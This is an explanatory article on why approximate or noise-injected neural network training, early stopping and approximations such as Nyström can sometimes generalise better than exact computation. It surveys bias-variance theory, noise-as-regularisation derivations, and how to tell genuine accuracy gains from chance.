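# Why approximate or noisy neural networks sometimes generalise better than exact ones

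## What it means for an approximation to generalise better

Some neural networks classify new images slightly more accurately after engineers replace their exact multipliers, the circuits that multiply numbers, with approximate ones that make errors. Ansari, Mrazek and colleagues saw this with a few of the 600 approximate designs they tested in *Improving the Accuracy and Hardware Efficiency of Neural Networks Using Approximate Multipliers* (2019). They suspected that the errors act as noise that stops a network from fitting its training data too closely. Other researchers have reported similar results from rounded weights, truncated gradients and deliberately added random noise.

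A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training uses examples with known answers, such as photographs labelled "cat" or "ship", and changes the weights step by step to lower the loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from those answers. The standard method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), approximates the full data by calculating each change from a small random batch of examples. Computers also round the numbers they store, and chip designers simplify circuits to save power. Such approximations often reduce accuracy slightly, as one would expect. To find out whether an approximation has helped, researchers need an exact counterpart, meaning the same model trained or run without the approximation and tuned with equal care.

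### Training error, test error and the gap between them

Training error is the share of the training examples that a model gets wrong. Test error is the share it gets wrong on examples that played no part in training. If a digit reader misreads 1% of its training images and 3% of its test images, its generalisation gap, test error minus training error, is 2 percentage points. Behind the test error stands a quantity that nobody can compute, the probability that a model h misclassifies a fresh example (X, Y) from the same source as the training data. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, call it the true risk:

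L(h) = P[h(X) ≠ Y]

Test error uses a finite number of examples to estimate a network's expected error on new data, so a small difference in test error between an approximate network and an exact one may be due to chance.

A model overfits when it does well on the training data by relying on regularities that exist only there. The University of Toronto course notes *Lecture 5* (2020) give an example. If pixel 122 happens to be on in every training image of a 9 and off in all the others, a model can pick out the training 9s perfectly from that one pixel, and it will then fail on new ones.

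Test error is what counts, and a small gap between training and test error is not an achievement by itself. A program that guesses digits at random is wrong about 90% of the time on both old and new images, so its gap is roughly zero. The textbook chapter *Generalization*, in Dive into Deep Learning, also says that the gap matters only when it keeps us from lowering the error on new data.

Bias and variance are two different ways of being wrong. Imagine training the same kind of model many times, each time on a fresh sample of data. Bias is the distance between the average of the resulting predictions and the best possible prediction; variance is the scatter of the predictions around their own average. An estate agent who prices every house at the city average has a large bias and almost no variance. One who copies the price of the most similar house sold last month has little bias and a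 lot of variance. For squared error the pieces add up exactly, and the University of Toronto notes give the derivation:

E[(y − t)²] = (E[y] − y₀)² + Var(y) + Var(t)

In this formula y is the model's prediction, t the true answer and y₀ the best prediction anyone could make. Var(t) is randomness in the answers themselves, which no method removes. An approximation that adds 1 unit to the squared bias and takes 2 units off the variance therefore lowers the expected error by 1. (Counts of misclassified images do not split up this neatly, though the intuition mostly carries over.)

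A regulariser is anything that steers training away from the closest possible fit to the training data, with the aim of lowering test error. Explicit regularisation is a penalty or constraint written into the training objective. The usual example is weight decay, which adds (λ/2) Σ wⱼ² to the loss, with λ setting the strength. Suppose two inputs always take the same value in the training data, and the right output is their sum. Weights of (1, 1) and (−8, 10) fit equally well, but with λ = 1 the penalty is 1 for the first pair and 82 for the second, so training favours (1, 1). On a new example with inputs (1, 0), the weights (1, 1) give the correct output of 1, while (−8, 10) give −8.

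Implicit regularisation is a preference among solutions that comes from the training procedure rather than from the objective. Early stopping and SGD are both examples. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) pointed out that SGD on linear models ends at a solution with small weights, although the loss contains no term for their size. Noise injection, which adds random disturbances during training, usually counts as implicit too, though for some kinds of noise one can derive the explicit penalty it amounts to.

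### Why the lowest training loss is the wrong target

By definition, test error equals training error plus the generalisation gap. A more exact computation helps lower the training loss but does not necessarily narrow the gap. If an approximation raises training error by 1 point but narrows the gap by 1.5 points, test error falls by half a point.

Berner, Grohs and colleagues (2021), in *The Modern Mathematics of Deep Learning*, put this more formally. They bound the difference between a trained model's risk R(f) and the lowest achievable risk R₀ by a sum:

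R(f) − R₀ ≤ ε_opt + 2ε_gen + ε_approx

The optimisation error ε_opt measures how far training stopped short of the lowest possible training loss. ε_gen is the largest mismatch between training loss and true risk among all the models the network can represent, and ε_approx is the shortfall of the best of those models. Exact arithmetic and exact gradients can shrink only ε_opt. Once that is small next to the mismatch, extra precision buys very little. (Berner and colleagues call ε_approx the "approximation error", an unlucky clash with the engineering sense of the term, which is the difference between an approximate computation and the exact one. The engineering sense is the relevant one for multipliers and rounded weights.)

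Modern networks often reach zero training error regardless of the training setup. Zhang and colleagues trained the image network Inception on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, with and without two common regularisers, weight decay and random cropping of the images. They also trained it on a copy of the data with every label replaced by a random one.

| Labels | Random cropping | Weight decay | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
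|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | yes | yes | 100% | 89.05% |
| True | yes | no | 100% | 89.31% |
| True | no | yes | 100% | 86.03% |
| True | no | no | 100% | 85.75% |
| Random | no | no | 100% | 9.78% |

All five networks fit every training label exactly, which is called interpolation, but their accuracy on new images ranges from almost 90% down to chance. Evidently a network of this size can interpolate in many ways, some of which generalise far better than others, and training error does not distinguish between them.

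An approximation might then help just by changing which of the many perfect fits training reaches. Theory offers little guidance on whether that change improves generalisation. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that no theorem supports the popular account, in which training prefers simple solutions and simple solutions generalise. Classical theory connects good generalisation to the simplicity of a whole class of models, but no comparable result covers the simplicity of one model picked from a huge class.

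### Four questions to ask of every case

So there is room for a helpful error, but nothing yet makes any particular error helpful. Much depends on the answers to four questions.

1. Is the error random or fixed? Fresh random noise changes from step to step, so the weights cannot settle into a fit with any one draw of it. A rounding rule that turns 0.26 into 0.25 does so every time, and training can compensate for it. Calling a fixed error "noise" is an analogy, and it needs its own defence.

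2. Is the error zero on average? Networks spend most of their effort adding up products. If each of 1,000 products comes out too large by 0.01, the sum is off by 10. If the errors are independent, average zero and have a typical size of 0.01, they mostly cancel, and the sum is typically off by 0.01 × √1000, or about 0.3.

3. Does the error act in training, at test time or both? Training is what chooses the weights, so an error that appears only afterwards cannot be a regulariser in the sense defined above. If accuracy rises anyway, the explanation has to be something else.

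4. Was the exact counterpart tuned equally well? The strength of the noise is one more setting to adjust, so the noisy version easily gets more attempts than the exact one. Tuning is also a source of luck. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, repeated the search for good settings 20 times with each search method, allowing up to 200 trials per search and holding everything else fixed. The results varied on average about as much as they did when only the random initial weights changed.

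### Telling a gain from chance

A gain of a few tenths of a percentage point is easy to get by luck, and part of the luck lies in the test set. If a model has probability p of classifying a random image correctly, its measured accuracy on n independent images has a standard error (roughly, the typical distance between the measurement and the truth) of

√(p(1 − p)/n)

At 98% accuracy on 10,000 images, the standard error is √(0.98 × 0.02 / 10,000) = 0.0014, or 0.14 percentage points. It is much larger on small test sets. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives the example of a language model with 50% accuracy on HumanEval, a programming test of 164 problems, where the standard error is 4 percentage points.

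For two networks tested on separate sets of images, the standard error of the difference is √2 times as large as for one network's accuracy, so about 0.2 points at 98%. As a rule of thumb, a difference should be at least twice its standard error before one treats it as real. Testing both networks on the same images usually gives a more precise comparison, because only the images that exactly one of them gets right contribute to the difference. With 50 such images out of 10,000, the standard error is about √50/10,000, or 0.07 points. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends reporting these paired differences, with their standard errors, whenever comparing models.

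These formulas treat the trained networks as fixed, but training is also random. A random number generator sets the initial weights and the order of the examples, so changing its starting value, called the seed, produces a different network. In *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, Picard (2021) trained a small network on CIFAR-10 10,000 times, changing only the seed. Accuracy averaged 90.02%, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points and a range of 89.01% to 90.83%.

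In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) found that random seeds that score well on a test set are barely better than others. Jordan trained networks on CIFAR-10 60,000 times and split the test set in half. The top quarter of runs on one half beat the average on the other half by only 0.02 points. The standard deviation between runs was 0.15 points on the full test set, but only an estimated 0.03 points in true accuracy. Most of the difference between seeds therefore comes from which borderline test images the network happens to get right. Seeds differ more in true accuracy when training is unstable or unfinished. The estimated standard deviation of true accuracy was 0.52 points when Jordan cut training to 4 passes through the data, and about 2.1 points for fine-tuning the language model BERT-Large.

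Repeating the experiment with many seeds averages out this luck. With a standard deviation of 0.15 points per run, the difference between one approximate run and one exact run has a standard error of 0.21 points, which falls to 0.07 with ten runs of each. In simulations based on five real tasks, Bouthillier and colleagues found that comparing single runs produced a false winner about 10% of the time and missed about 75% of the improvements worth detecting. More seeds do not enlarge the test set, so the standard error from its limited size still has to be considered separately.

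Choosing the best of many approximations makes the problem worse. Suppose a team tries 100 approximations, none of which has any real effect, and runs each once. With the same spread of 0.15 points, the best of them will typically score almost 0.4 points above the average. Picard warned that researchers who keep adjusting a model may be searching for a lucky seed without knowing it. The team can avoid this bias by choosing the best approximation on one set of data and measuring it on another.

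### Tolerating noise, gaining from it, and gaining through regularisation

Even a solid accuracy figure can stand behind three quite different claims, and it is easy to slide from one to the next.

A network tolerates noise if its accuracy falls only a little. This is common and useful to chip designers, who may find the trade very worthwhile, but the network is still less accurate than the exact one. In *Deep Learning Training with Simulated Approximate Multipliers* (2020), approximate multipliers saved power and chip area but slightly lowered accuracy, and switching to exact multipliers for the last rounds of training reduced the loss. In *Using Libraries of Approximate Circuits in Design of Hardware Accelerators* (2020), a 32-layer network scored 88.22% on CIFAR-10 with exact multipliers and 86.86% with multipliers limited to about half the power.

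A network benefits from noise if it outperforms an equally tuned exact network by more than chance would explain. Tolerating noise is not evidence of a benefit, because when many approximations leave accuracy roughly unchanged, some will score slightly above the exact network by chance.

A better test score alone does not show that noise helped a network by regularising it. If noise acts as a regulariser, one would expect it to make the fit to the training data somewhat worse while improving the test score. If the training fit improves too, the noise may instead have helped the optimiser reach a lower loss. The distinction can be unclear even for weight decay, a standard regulariser. When Zhang and colleagues added weight decay to AlexNet, an older image network, trained with random cropping, test accuracy rose from 79.66% to 81.22%, and training accuracy also rose, from 99.82% to 99.90%.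 The rise in training accuracy is tiny and could be due to chance, but it shows no sign of the poorer fit that the standard explanation predicts.

When both networks fit every training label, comparing their training errors cannot explain why the approximate one generalises better, so further experiments are needed. One is to give the exact network a well-tuned explicit regulariser and see whether the approximate network's advantage disappears. Another is to replace a fixed approximation error with random noise of the same mean and spread. Noise is a plausible explanation if the gain remains, but if the gain disappears, it came from the particular pattern of errors.

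## Random noise on inputs and weights

The noise explanation is easiest to check for random noise that is independent, has zero mean and is redrawn at every step. Averaging the training loss over such noise gives the ordinary loss plus an extra term. In a linear model this term is a standard explicit regulariser, and in a network it is often close to such a regulariser.

### Noise on the input of a linear model

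Take a model with one weight w, which predicts wx for an input x whose true answer is t. At each training step, add fresh noise ξ with mean 0 and variance s² to the input. The squared error becomes

(t − w(x + ξ))² = (t − wx)² − 2(t − wx)wξ + w²ξ²

Now average over the noise. The middle term vanishes because ξ averages zero, and ξ² averages s²:

E[(t − w(x + ξ))²] = (t − wx)² + s²w²

With several inputs and uncorrelated noise, the extra term is s² times the sum of the squared weights. Fitting a linear model with this penalty is called ridge regression, and is the same as weight decay. Large weights magnify the noise in the output, so training favours small ones. The noise need not be small or have a particular distribution, but the average is accurate only over many draws. *An Equivalence between Sigmoidal Gain Scaling and Training with Noisy (Jittered) Input* (Reed, Marks and Oh, 1992) lists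 the many extra presentations of the data as a drawback of the method.

Whether the penalty helps depends on how uncertain the weight estimate is without it. Suppose the true weight is 1, the mean of x² is 1, and the least-squares estimate (the best fit without noise) is right on average but has variance 1 across training sets. Minimising the loss with noise of variance s² divides this estimate by 1 + s², so noise of variance 1 halves it. The average estimate becomes 0.5, which gives a squared bias of 0.25. Halving the estimate also divides its variance by four, to 0.25. The expected squared error therefore falls from 1 to 0.5.

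Now suppose there is much more data, and the variance of the least-squares estimate is only 0.01. The same noise still causes a squared bias of 0.25, but there is hardly any variance to remove. The expected squared error rises from 0.01 to 0.25 + 0.0025 = 0.2525, about 25 times as much.

In this example, the best noise variance equals the variance of the estimate. In the second case, that means noise of variance 0.01, which lowers the error by a negligible amount, from 0.01 to 0.0099.

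### Noise on the input of a network

A network's output y is a curved function of its input, so the average is less tidy. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, expanded the output for small noise:

y(x + ξ) ≈ y(x) + Σᵢ ξᵢ ∂y/∂xᵢ + ½ Σᵢⱼ ξᵢξⱼ ∂²y/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ

Substituting this into the squared error, averaging, and keeping terms up to s² gives

E[(y(x + ξ) − t)²] ≈ (y − t)² + s² Σᵢ (∂y/∂xᵢ)² + s² (y − t) Σᵢ ∂²y/∂xᵢ²

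The first added term penalises the output's sensitivity to its input. In the linear model the derivative is just w, which brings back s²w². The other added term multiplies the prediction error by the curvature of the output. It can be negative, with no lower limit, so it would make a dangerous penalty to minimise directly. (Bishop's printed formula has an extra factor of ½ on this term. Since the term drops out, the slip does no harm to his result.)

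Bishop dropped the curvature term because it is negligible at the minimum of the noisy loss when the noise is small. With squared error, the best output for an input is the average of its targets. At the minimum, the output differs from this average only by an amount of order s², so the curvature term, averaged over the targets, is of order s⁴. Individual errors y − t can still be large, because only their average at each input has to be small. The remaining term is a Tikhonov regulariser, a penalty on the squared size of a function or its derivatives. For cross-entropy, a common loss for classification, Bishop obtained the same penalty with each squared derivative divided by y(1 − y).

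This argument requires small noise, plenty of data, a network flexible enough to represent the average answer, and training that reaches the minimum. It also holds for a network that interpolates its training data, since y − t is then close to zero at every training point. Partway through training, the curvature term may matter a good deal.

The result also identifies the penalty but does not show that it lowers test error. With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible network, the exact fit would be the best predictor and noise could only add bias, much as in the second one-weight case. If noise works through a penalty, one could also apply that penalty directly. In *Regularization and Complexity Control in Feed-forward Networks* (1995), Bishop compared training with noise, explicit regularisation, early stopping and the choice of architecture, and recommended explicit regularisation for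 most practical applications.

### Noise on the weights

The calculation for weights is shorter. Let L(w) be the training loss, and add independent noise ε of variance s² to every weight. To second order,

L(w + ε) ≈ L(w) + Σᵢ εᵢ ∂L/∂wᵢ + ½ Σᵢⱼ εᵢεⱼ Hᵢⱼ

Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives ∂²L/∂wᵢ∂wⱼ. The first-order term averages zero, and so do the products of noise on two different weights. Only the diagonal survives:

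E[L(w + ε)] ≈ L(w) + (s²/2) tr(H)

The trace tr(H) is the sum of the diagonal entries, and it adds up the curvature of the loss over all the weights. Imagine two minima with equal training loss, one with a trace of 100 and the other with a trace of 1. Noise with s = 0.1 adds 0.5 to the loss at the first and only 0.005 at the second, so noisy training favours the flatter one. (Whether flatter minima generalise better is a separate and disputed question.)

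Weight noise does nothing useful in the linear model. The average of (t − (w + ε)x)² is (t − wx)² + s²x², and the extra term is the same for every w. A penalty appears once the network has layers that multiply one another. In the smallest example, y = vux with weights u and v, the average squared error is

(t − vux)² + s²x²(u² + v²) + s⁴x²

This looks like weight decay, but it affects the model differently because predictions depend only on the product m = vu. The smallest possible value of u² + v² for a given m is 2|m|, so training penalises the absolute value of m, whereas ridge regression penalises its square. *Explicit Regularization in Overparametrized Models via Noise Injection* (Orvieto, Kersting and colleagues, 2023) derives penalties of this kind for several simple models. One of them is the lasso, a penalty on absolute values that can push small weights to exactly zero. For linear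 networks with full weight matrices, the paper derives a penalty that favours low-rank solutions, which use only a few independent directions in the data.

### Early experiments

Interest in weight noise came partly from analogue chips, which compute with inexact weights. Engineers had long assumed that this inaccuracy must harm training. Murray and Edwards tested the assumption in simulation in *Synaptic Weight Noise During MLP Learning Enhances Fault-Tolerance, Generalisation and Learning Trajectory* (1992). They trained small networks to decide whether a 16 × 16 pixel patch of a photographed face showed an eye. During training they added random noise of up to 40% of each weight's size, and reduced it to 1% as training converged. They trained 35 sets of weights at each noise level and tested them on new faces.

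| Maximum weight noise | Test patches classified correctly |
|---|---|
| 0% | 67.9% |
| 10% | 70.4% |
| 20% | 70.4% |
| 30% | 72.5% |
| 40% | 75.4% |

A gain of 7.6 points over that many networks is unlikely to be due to lucky random seeds. However, Murray and Edwards did not compare the noise with a tuned explicit penalty such as weight decay, which might have regularised the networks equally well. They also acknowledged that their second-order expansion is not quantitatively valid at 40% noise, where the gain was largest.

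They attributed the benefit to two terms. They expected the sensitivity penalty to push hidden units firmly on or off, so that small changes in the input would rarely flip them. They also argued that the curvature term, which Bishop drops, can steer early training towards promising regions that the plain loss would not reveal, because the term can be negative while errors are still large. In a letter-recognition task, moderate noise shortened training on average over 1,000 random starting points per noise level. This is a benefit to optimisation and could occur without any regularisation.

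In *Effects of Noise on Convergence and Generalization in Recurrent Networks*, Jim, Horne and Giles found that a controlled amount of weight noise could also improve convergence and generalisation in networks that process sequences step by step.

*The Effects of Adding Noise During Backpropagation Training on a Generalization Performance* (An, 1996) compared types of noise more systematically. An derived the loss that training minimises under noise on the inputs, outputs, weights and weight updates, then ran simulations on one regression problem and one classification problem. Input noise improved generalisation on both, weight noise helped only with classification, and the other kinds had practically no effect. The analysis explains this result for weak output noise, which adds a constant to the loss. Label noise can still matter by changing the path that training takes, which an averaged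 loss leaves out. An also qualified the equivalence in Bishop's title, describing the penalties from input noise as "related to, but distinct from" those of ordinary regularisation.

### An exact result for random features

The expansions above hold only for small noise. For squared error there is also an identity that holds for any network and any amount of noise, with the mean and variance taken over the noise:

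E[(t − y)²] = (t − E[y])² + Var(y)

Training with noise fits the network's average output to the target and penalises variation around that average. Bishop's sensitivity term approximates this variation when the noise is small, and his curvature term comes from the shift that noise causes in the average output.

Dhifallah and Lu (2021), in *On the Inherent Regularization Effects of Noise Injection During Training*, worked out both parts for the random-feature model. This is a two-layer network whose first layer F is random and fixed, so that training adjusts only the output weights w. They gave each training input several noisy copies. As the numbers of examples, inputs and features grow in proportion, and the number of copies then grows too, the training and test errors converge to those of a model trained without noise but with two changes. The loss gains the penalty

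½ (a²‖Fw‖² + b²‖w‖²)

and the hidden units get a new activation function, the function that each unit applies to its summed input. The constants a and b depend on the noise and on the original activation. If the activation is linear, then b = 0, a = s and Fw is the model's overall weight on each input, which leads straight back to s²w². With a curved activation, there is an extra ridge penalty on the output weights themselves.

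Averaging the original activation over the noise gives one that meets their conditions. This averaging turns a hard step into a gentle slope, for instance. Three decades earlier, Reed and colleagues had shown a related smoothing effect, in which noisy inputs effectively blur the target function.

The result depends on a conjecture that, in the large-size limit, Gaussian variables with matching means and correlations can replace the noisy features. Other researchers had proved only a special case without noise. But in simulations with several hundred inputs, the predictions closely matched the measured errors, and in some settings 70 to 100 noisy copies were enough to reach the limit. For the activations examined, test error fell to a single minimum and then rose as the noise grew stronger, as in the one-weight example.

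### Why noise on every weight fails in wide networks

The term s⁴x² in the two-weight example can become a problem in wider networks, because it grows with the number of hidden units. With d hidden units, the output is y = Σⱼ vⱼuⱼx. The useful penalty becomes s²x²(Σuⱼ² + Σvⱼ²), and the leftover term becomes d·s⁴x², because the noise on uⱼ multiplies the noise on vⱼ once in every unit.

Suppose both sums of squares are 1, x² is 1 and s = 0.05. The useful penalty is then 0.005 at any width. The leftover term is 0.0003 with 50 hidden units and 0.031 with 5,000, which is about six times the useful penalty. Orvieto and colleagues call this growth "variance explosion". In a network this simple, the leftover term does not depend on the weights, so it cannot move the minimum. But each training step uses a single random draw of the noise, and as the output varies more between draws, so does the gradient.

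Their remedy is to perturb one randomly chosen layer at each step, so that noise in one layer never multiplies noise in another. Because this perturbs each layer less often, they multiply the noise variance by M in a network of M layers, which keeps the average penalty the same.

The experiments used fully connected networks trained on 1,024 clothing images from Fashion-MNIST, with full-batch gradient descent to avoid noise from random batches. In networks with 500 units per layer, both kinds of noise lowered the Hessian trace and raised test accuracy. With 5,000 units per layer, only layer-wise noise helped.

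The gain was smaller in a more realistic setting. Layer-wise noise raised the CIFAR-10 accuracy of ResNet18, a standard image network with about 11 million weights, by 0.3 points, from around 94.4% to about 94.7%. Noise on all the weights at once helped only when it was very weak, and it reduced accuracy when s exceeded 0.1. Each result averages three runs. Given the spread between runs that Jordan found on CIFAR-10, the difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 0.12 points, so the 0.3-point gain is probably not just luck. However, it is somewhat overstated, because it comes from whichever of several noise strengths had the best test accuracy.

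### Noise penalties in current models

Recent papers still use the old expansion. *PRISM* (2026) applies it to noise on a language model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words or parts of words. *Jacobian-guided Noise Injection for Quantization Robustness in Large Language Models* (2026) starts from the same term, (s²/2) tr(H), and adds more noise where the model is more sensitive, to prepare the model for later rounding.

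Experiments that measure curvature suggest that the penalty explains only part of the effect of weight noise. *Variational Learning Finds Flatter Solutions at the Edge of Stability* (Ghosh, Cong and colleagues, 2025) studied how weight noise changes the point at which training becomes unstable. Ordinary gradient descent with step size ρ overshoots by more and more if the curvature in some direction exceeds 2/ρ, and in practice the largest curvature in a network tends to rise to about that value and stay near it. The paper proved that, for a quadratic loss with weight noise, the curvature must stay below a lower limit to guarantee progress on average. This limit falls as the noise gets stronger, or as training averages over fewer noise draws per step.

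The scatter of the individual steps must explain part of this effect, because a penalty cannot explain it. On a quadratic loss, the Hessian trace is constant, and averaging over more noise draws leaves the expected penalty unchanged. In full-batch training on CIFAR-10, Ghosh and colleagues found lower curvature and better test accuracy with weight noise in three kinds of network, including a vision transformer.

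Noise does not always flatten the loss, however. In *WinQ* (2026), noise sped up the training of a one-billion-parameter Llama language model with 2-bit weights, but the noisy models had more strongly negative curvature and slightly larger gradients than models trained without noise. This is compatible with the trace formula because negative curvature lowers the trace. A low trace therefore indicates flatness only near a minimum, where no direction curves downwards.

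*Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (2026) tests a more direct approach, a penalty based on how much a model's output changes under noise. In a next-token prediction task, the penalty made the loss on held-out data fall earlier and much faster. Reaching a low loss sooner is useful, but it is a different benefit from a lower final loss.

Accuracy gains in fine-tuning, where developers adapt a trained model to a new task, are mostly modest. In *Flat-LoRA*, Li, He and colleagues (2024) used a common method that freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to them. They added noise to the combined weights and divided its variance by the number of inputs to each layer, which keeps the disturbance from growing as layers get wider. On five language tasks, with three trials each, the T5-Base model improved by an average of 0.48 or 0.57 points, depending on the size of the correction.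 The gains were larger on two small datasets, at 1.19 and 0.94 points. This fits the one-weight example, in which noise helps when scarce data leave the estimate uncertain.

NEFTune, which adds noise to the embeddings during fine-tuning, produced a far bigger gain. According to *Instruction Finetuning DeepSeek-R1-8B Model Using LoRA and NEFTune* (2026), it raised LLaMA-2-7B's AlpacaEval score from 29.79% to 64.69%. AlpacaEval uses another language model to judge which of two answers is better, so the score measures which answers that model prefers, and the increase cannot be read as a drop in test error.

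Results across a wider range of models are less consistent. *Noise Augmented Fine Tuning for Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) tests adding noise to all layers or only selected ones in models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families. Fine-tuning with noise often beat ordinary fine-tuning, but the effect varied with the task and the model. The gains also depended on choosing the noise settings and layers carefully, so some of them may come from unequal tuning of the two methods.

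## Linear models in which the exact fit is provably worse

An approximation can also beat the exact solution without injected noise. Linear models are the best example, because one can calculate the expected error of both solutions and compare them.

### Stopping gradient descent early

Least squares looks for the weights with the smallest total squared error on the training data. Gradient descent approaches them step by step, so stopping after t steps leaves an approximation. Consider one direction in which the loss has curvature c, and call the exact solution along it ŵ. The gradient at w is c(w − ŵ), so a step with learning rate η multiplies the remaining distance to ŵ by 1 − ηc. Starting from zero, with ηc below 1, the weight after t steps is

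w_t = (1 − (1 − ηc)^t) ŵ

Ridge regression, which also results from noise on the inputs, multiplies ŵ by c/(c + λ) instead. Both methods are spectral filters, meaning that they scale each direction by an amount that depends on its curvature. They leave steep directions nearly alone and shrink flat ones towards zero. A ridge penalty of λ = 1/(ηt) gives roughly the same filter as t steps. With a learning rate of 0.1 and 50 steps, that means λ = 0.2:

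| Curvature | Share of ŵ kept by early stopping | Share kept by ridge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.5% | 83.3% |
| 0.01 | 4.9% | 4.8% |

Shrinking the weights along flat directions can help because the training inputs vary little in those directions, so the data determine the weights poorly. If the labels contain noise of variance σ², the least-squares weight along a direction of curvature c has variance σ²/(nc) with n examples. Suppose σ²/n is 0.01 and the true weight is 0.5 in both directions of the table. The exact solution has an expected squared error of 0.01 in the steep direction and 1 in the flat one, for a total of 1.01. After 50 steps the total is 0.24, nearly all of it from bias in the flat direction. The prediction error, which multiplies the squared error in each direction by its curvature, falls from 0.020 to 0.012.

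As with noise on the inputs, the benefit depends on data being scarce. With a hundred times as much data, the exact solution would clearly be better. For least squares, *On Regularization via Early Stopping for Least Squares Regression* (2024) works out when early stopping helps.

Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, compared early stopping with ridge regression in the limit of very small steps. They proved that, for any input data, early stopping's expected squared error in the weights is at most 1.69 times that of ridge with the matching penalty. When both methods use their best settings and the true weights favour no direction, early stopping's average error is between 1 and 1.22 times that of ridge. In a simulation with 500 examples and 1,000 inputs, the ratio was 1.004.

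Early stopping can also do much better than ridge, because it hardly shrinks the estimate along the steep directions. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression*, proved that its excess error is always at most a constant factor times ridge's. For some families of problems, its error also falls faster than ridge's as the data grow, even when ridge has the best possible penalty. *Implicit vs. explicit regularization for high-dimensional gradient descent* (2025) shows that, in a setting where ridge is optimal, early stopping matches it only in degenerate cases. The two results are compatible because early stopping can have a larger error than ridge and still stay within the constant factor.

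The case against the exact fit is stronger for logistic regression, a linear model that predicts the probability of each class. With more weights than examples, a model can often separate the training classes perfectly, and gradient descent then keeps enlarging the weights, which makes the predictions more confident. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues proved in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (2025) that the excess loss on new data vanishes with early stopping but grows without limit if training continues. They also proved that early stopping needs only polynomially many examples to reach a small excess classification error, whereas any method that fits every training label can need exponentially many.

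### Approximate algorithms as exact solutions of another problem

The weights after t steps only approximate the least-squares solution, but they are the exact solution of a different problem. To find it, give each direction its own ridge penalty q, which multiplies ŵ by c/(c + q). Setting this equal to 1 − (1 − ηc)^t gives

q = c(1 − ηc)^t / (1 − (1 − ηc)^t)

Ali and colleagues proved that each step of gradient descent exactly minimises the squared error plus this penalty. In the example above, q is 0.005 in the steep direction and 0.195 in the flat one. Because the penalty here is known from theory, *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) uses early stopping in least squares to test a method for estimating implicit penalties.

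Mahoney (2012) argued in *Approximate Computation and Implicit Regularization for Very Large-scale Data Analysis* that this happens much more widely: "approximate computation, in and of itself, can implicitly lead to statistical regularization". An approximate algorithm may therefore be both faster and better than an exact one.

His clearest example is a graph, such as a set of web pages and the links between them. To find groups of related pages, one can give every page a number so that linked pages get similar numbers. The best assignment, apart from a trivial one, is the eigenvector with the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of the graph's Laplacian, a matrix built from the links. On a very large graph, it takes less computation to place some "charge" on the pages, let it spread along the links and stop before it settles.

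Spreading like heat for a time t multiplies the charge's component along an eigenvector with eigenvalue μ by e^(−tμ). Suppose the two smallest non-zero eigenvalues are 0.10 and 0.11. The exact answer uses only the eigenvector for 0.10, although a few missing links might have reversed the order of the two eigenvalues. At t = 10, their multipliers are in the ratio 52 to 48, so the approximate answer depends much less on which eigenvalue is smaller.

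Scaled to add up to one, the multipliers are exactly the weights pᵢ that minimise

Σ pᵢμᵢ + (1/t) Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

The first term alone would put all the weight on the smallest eigenvalue. The second is an entropy penalty, which favours spreading the weight over several eigenvectors and grows weaker as t increases. *Implementing regularization implicitly via approximate eigenvector computation* (2010) gives the underlying theorem, which also covers two other ways of spreading the charge, each with its own penalty. One of them is PageRank, which Google used in its early ranking of web pages.

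The theorem, like Bishop's result for input noise, does not show that the penalty improves predictions. Mahoney had only experimental evidence for the related problem of cutting a graph into clusters. In social and information networks, one approximate algorithm usually scored better on the stated objective, while another often found more compact clusters. He knew of no proof that either algorithm exactly solves a regularised version of the problem.

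### Fewer columns in a kernel method

Kernel ridge regression's prediction for a new input x is Σ αᵢK(xᵢ, x), where the kernel K measures how similar x is to training input xᵢ, and training sets the coefficients αᵢ. The exact method needs a table of similarities between all pairs of the n training examples, which has n² entries. The Nyström approximation picks m of the examples at random and sums over only those, so it needs only m columns of the table.

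Using fewer columns saves memory, but it also restricts the functions that the model can represent. Rudi, Camoriano and Rosasco (2015), in *Less is More*, showed that this restriction can do the work of the ridge penalty λ. Leaving out constants, they bounded the square root of the excess error by

sampling error + C(m)^a + λ^a

The exponent a lies between ½ and 1 and depends on how smooth the target function is. C(m) is the error added by using only m columns, and it shrinks as m grows. Since C(m) enters the bound in the same way as λ, one can set λ = (log m)/m and tune only m.

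In the least favourable case the theorem covers, 3√n log n columns are enough, or about 41,000 for a million examples. With that many columns, the excess error falls in proportion to 1/√n with high probability, which is the best rate any method can guarantee under the theorem's assumptions. Exact kernel ridge regression achieves the same rate with a well-chosen λ, so the approximation is clearly more accurate only than an exact method with too little regularisation.

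The experiments fit this reading. On pumadyn32nh, a regression benchmark with 8,192 examples, the average test error over ten trials was 0.33 both with 62 columns and λ = 10⁻⁷ and with 1,000 columns and λ = 10⁻³. Using fewer columns therefore made up for a penalty 10,000 times weaker. For some fixed values of λ, adding columns increased the validation error. Fewer columns were a less effective substitute for the penalty on a breast cancer dataset, where 67 columns with almost no penalty misclassified 1.86% of test cases, compared with 1.24% for 300 columns with a larger penalty.

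On a dataset about computer processors, Rudi and colleagues report a test error of 2.85 for their version of Nyström and 7.27 for exact kernel regression. They took the exact result from an earlier paper, in which an ordinary Nyström method scored 6.76. Since two versions of the same approximation differ by almost as much, most of the gap probably comes from how each team tuned its models.

### When the best predictor overshoots its training data

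Early stopping and Nyström both stop a model short of fitting its training data exactly. *The Fourth Quadrant* (Ranade and Sahai, 2026) gives a linear problem in which the best solution goes past the exact fit, even though the labels contain no noise.

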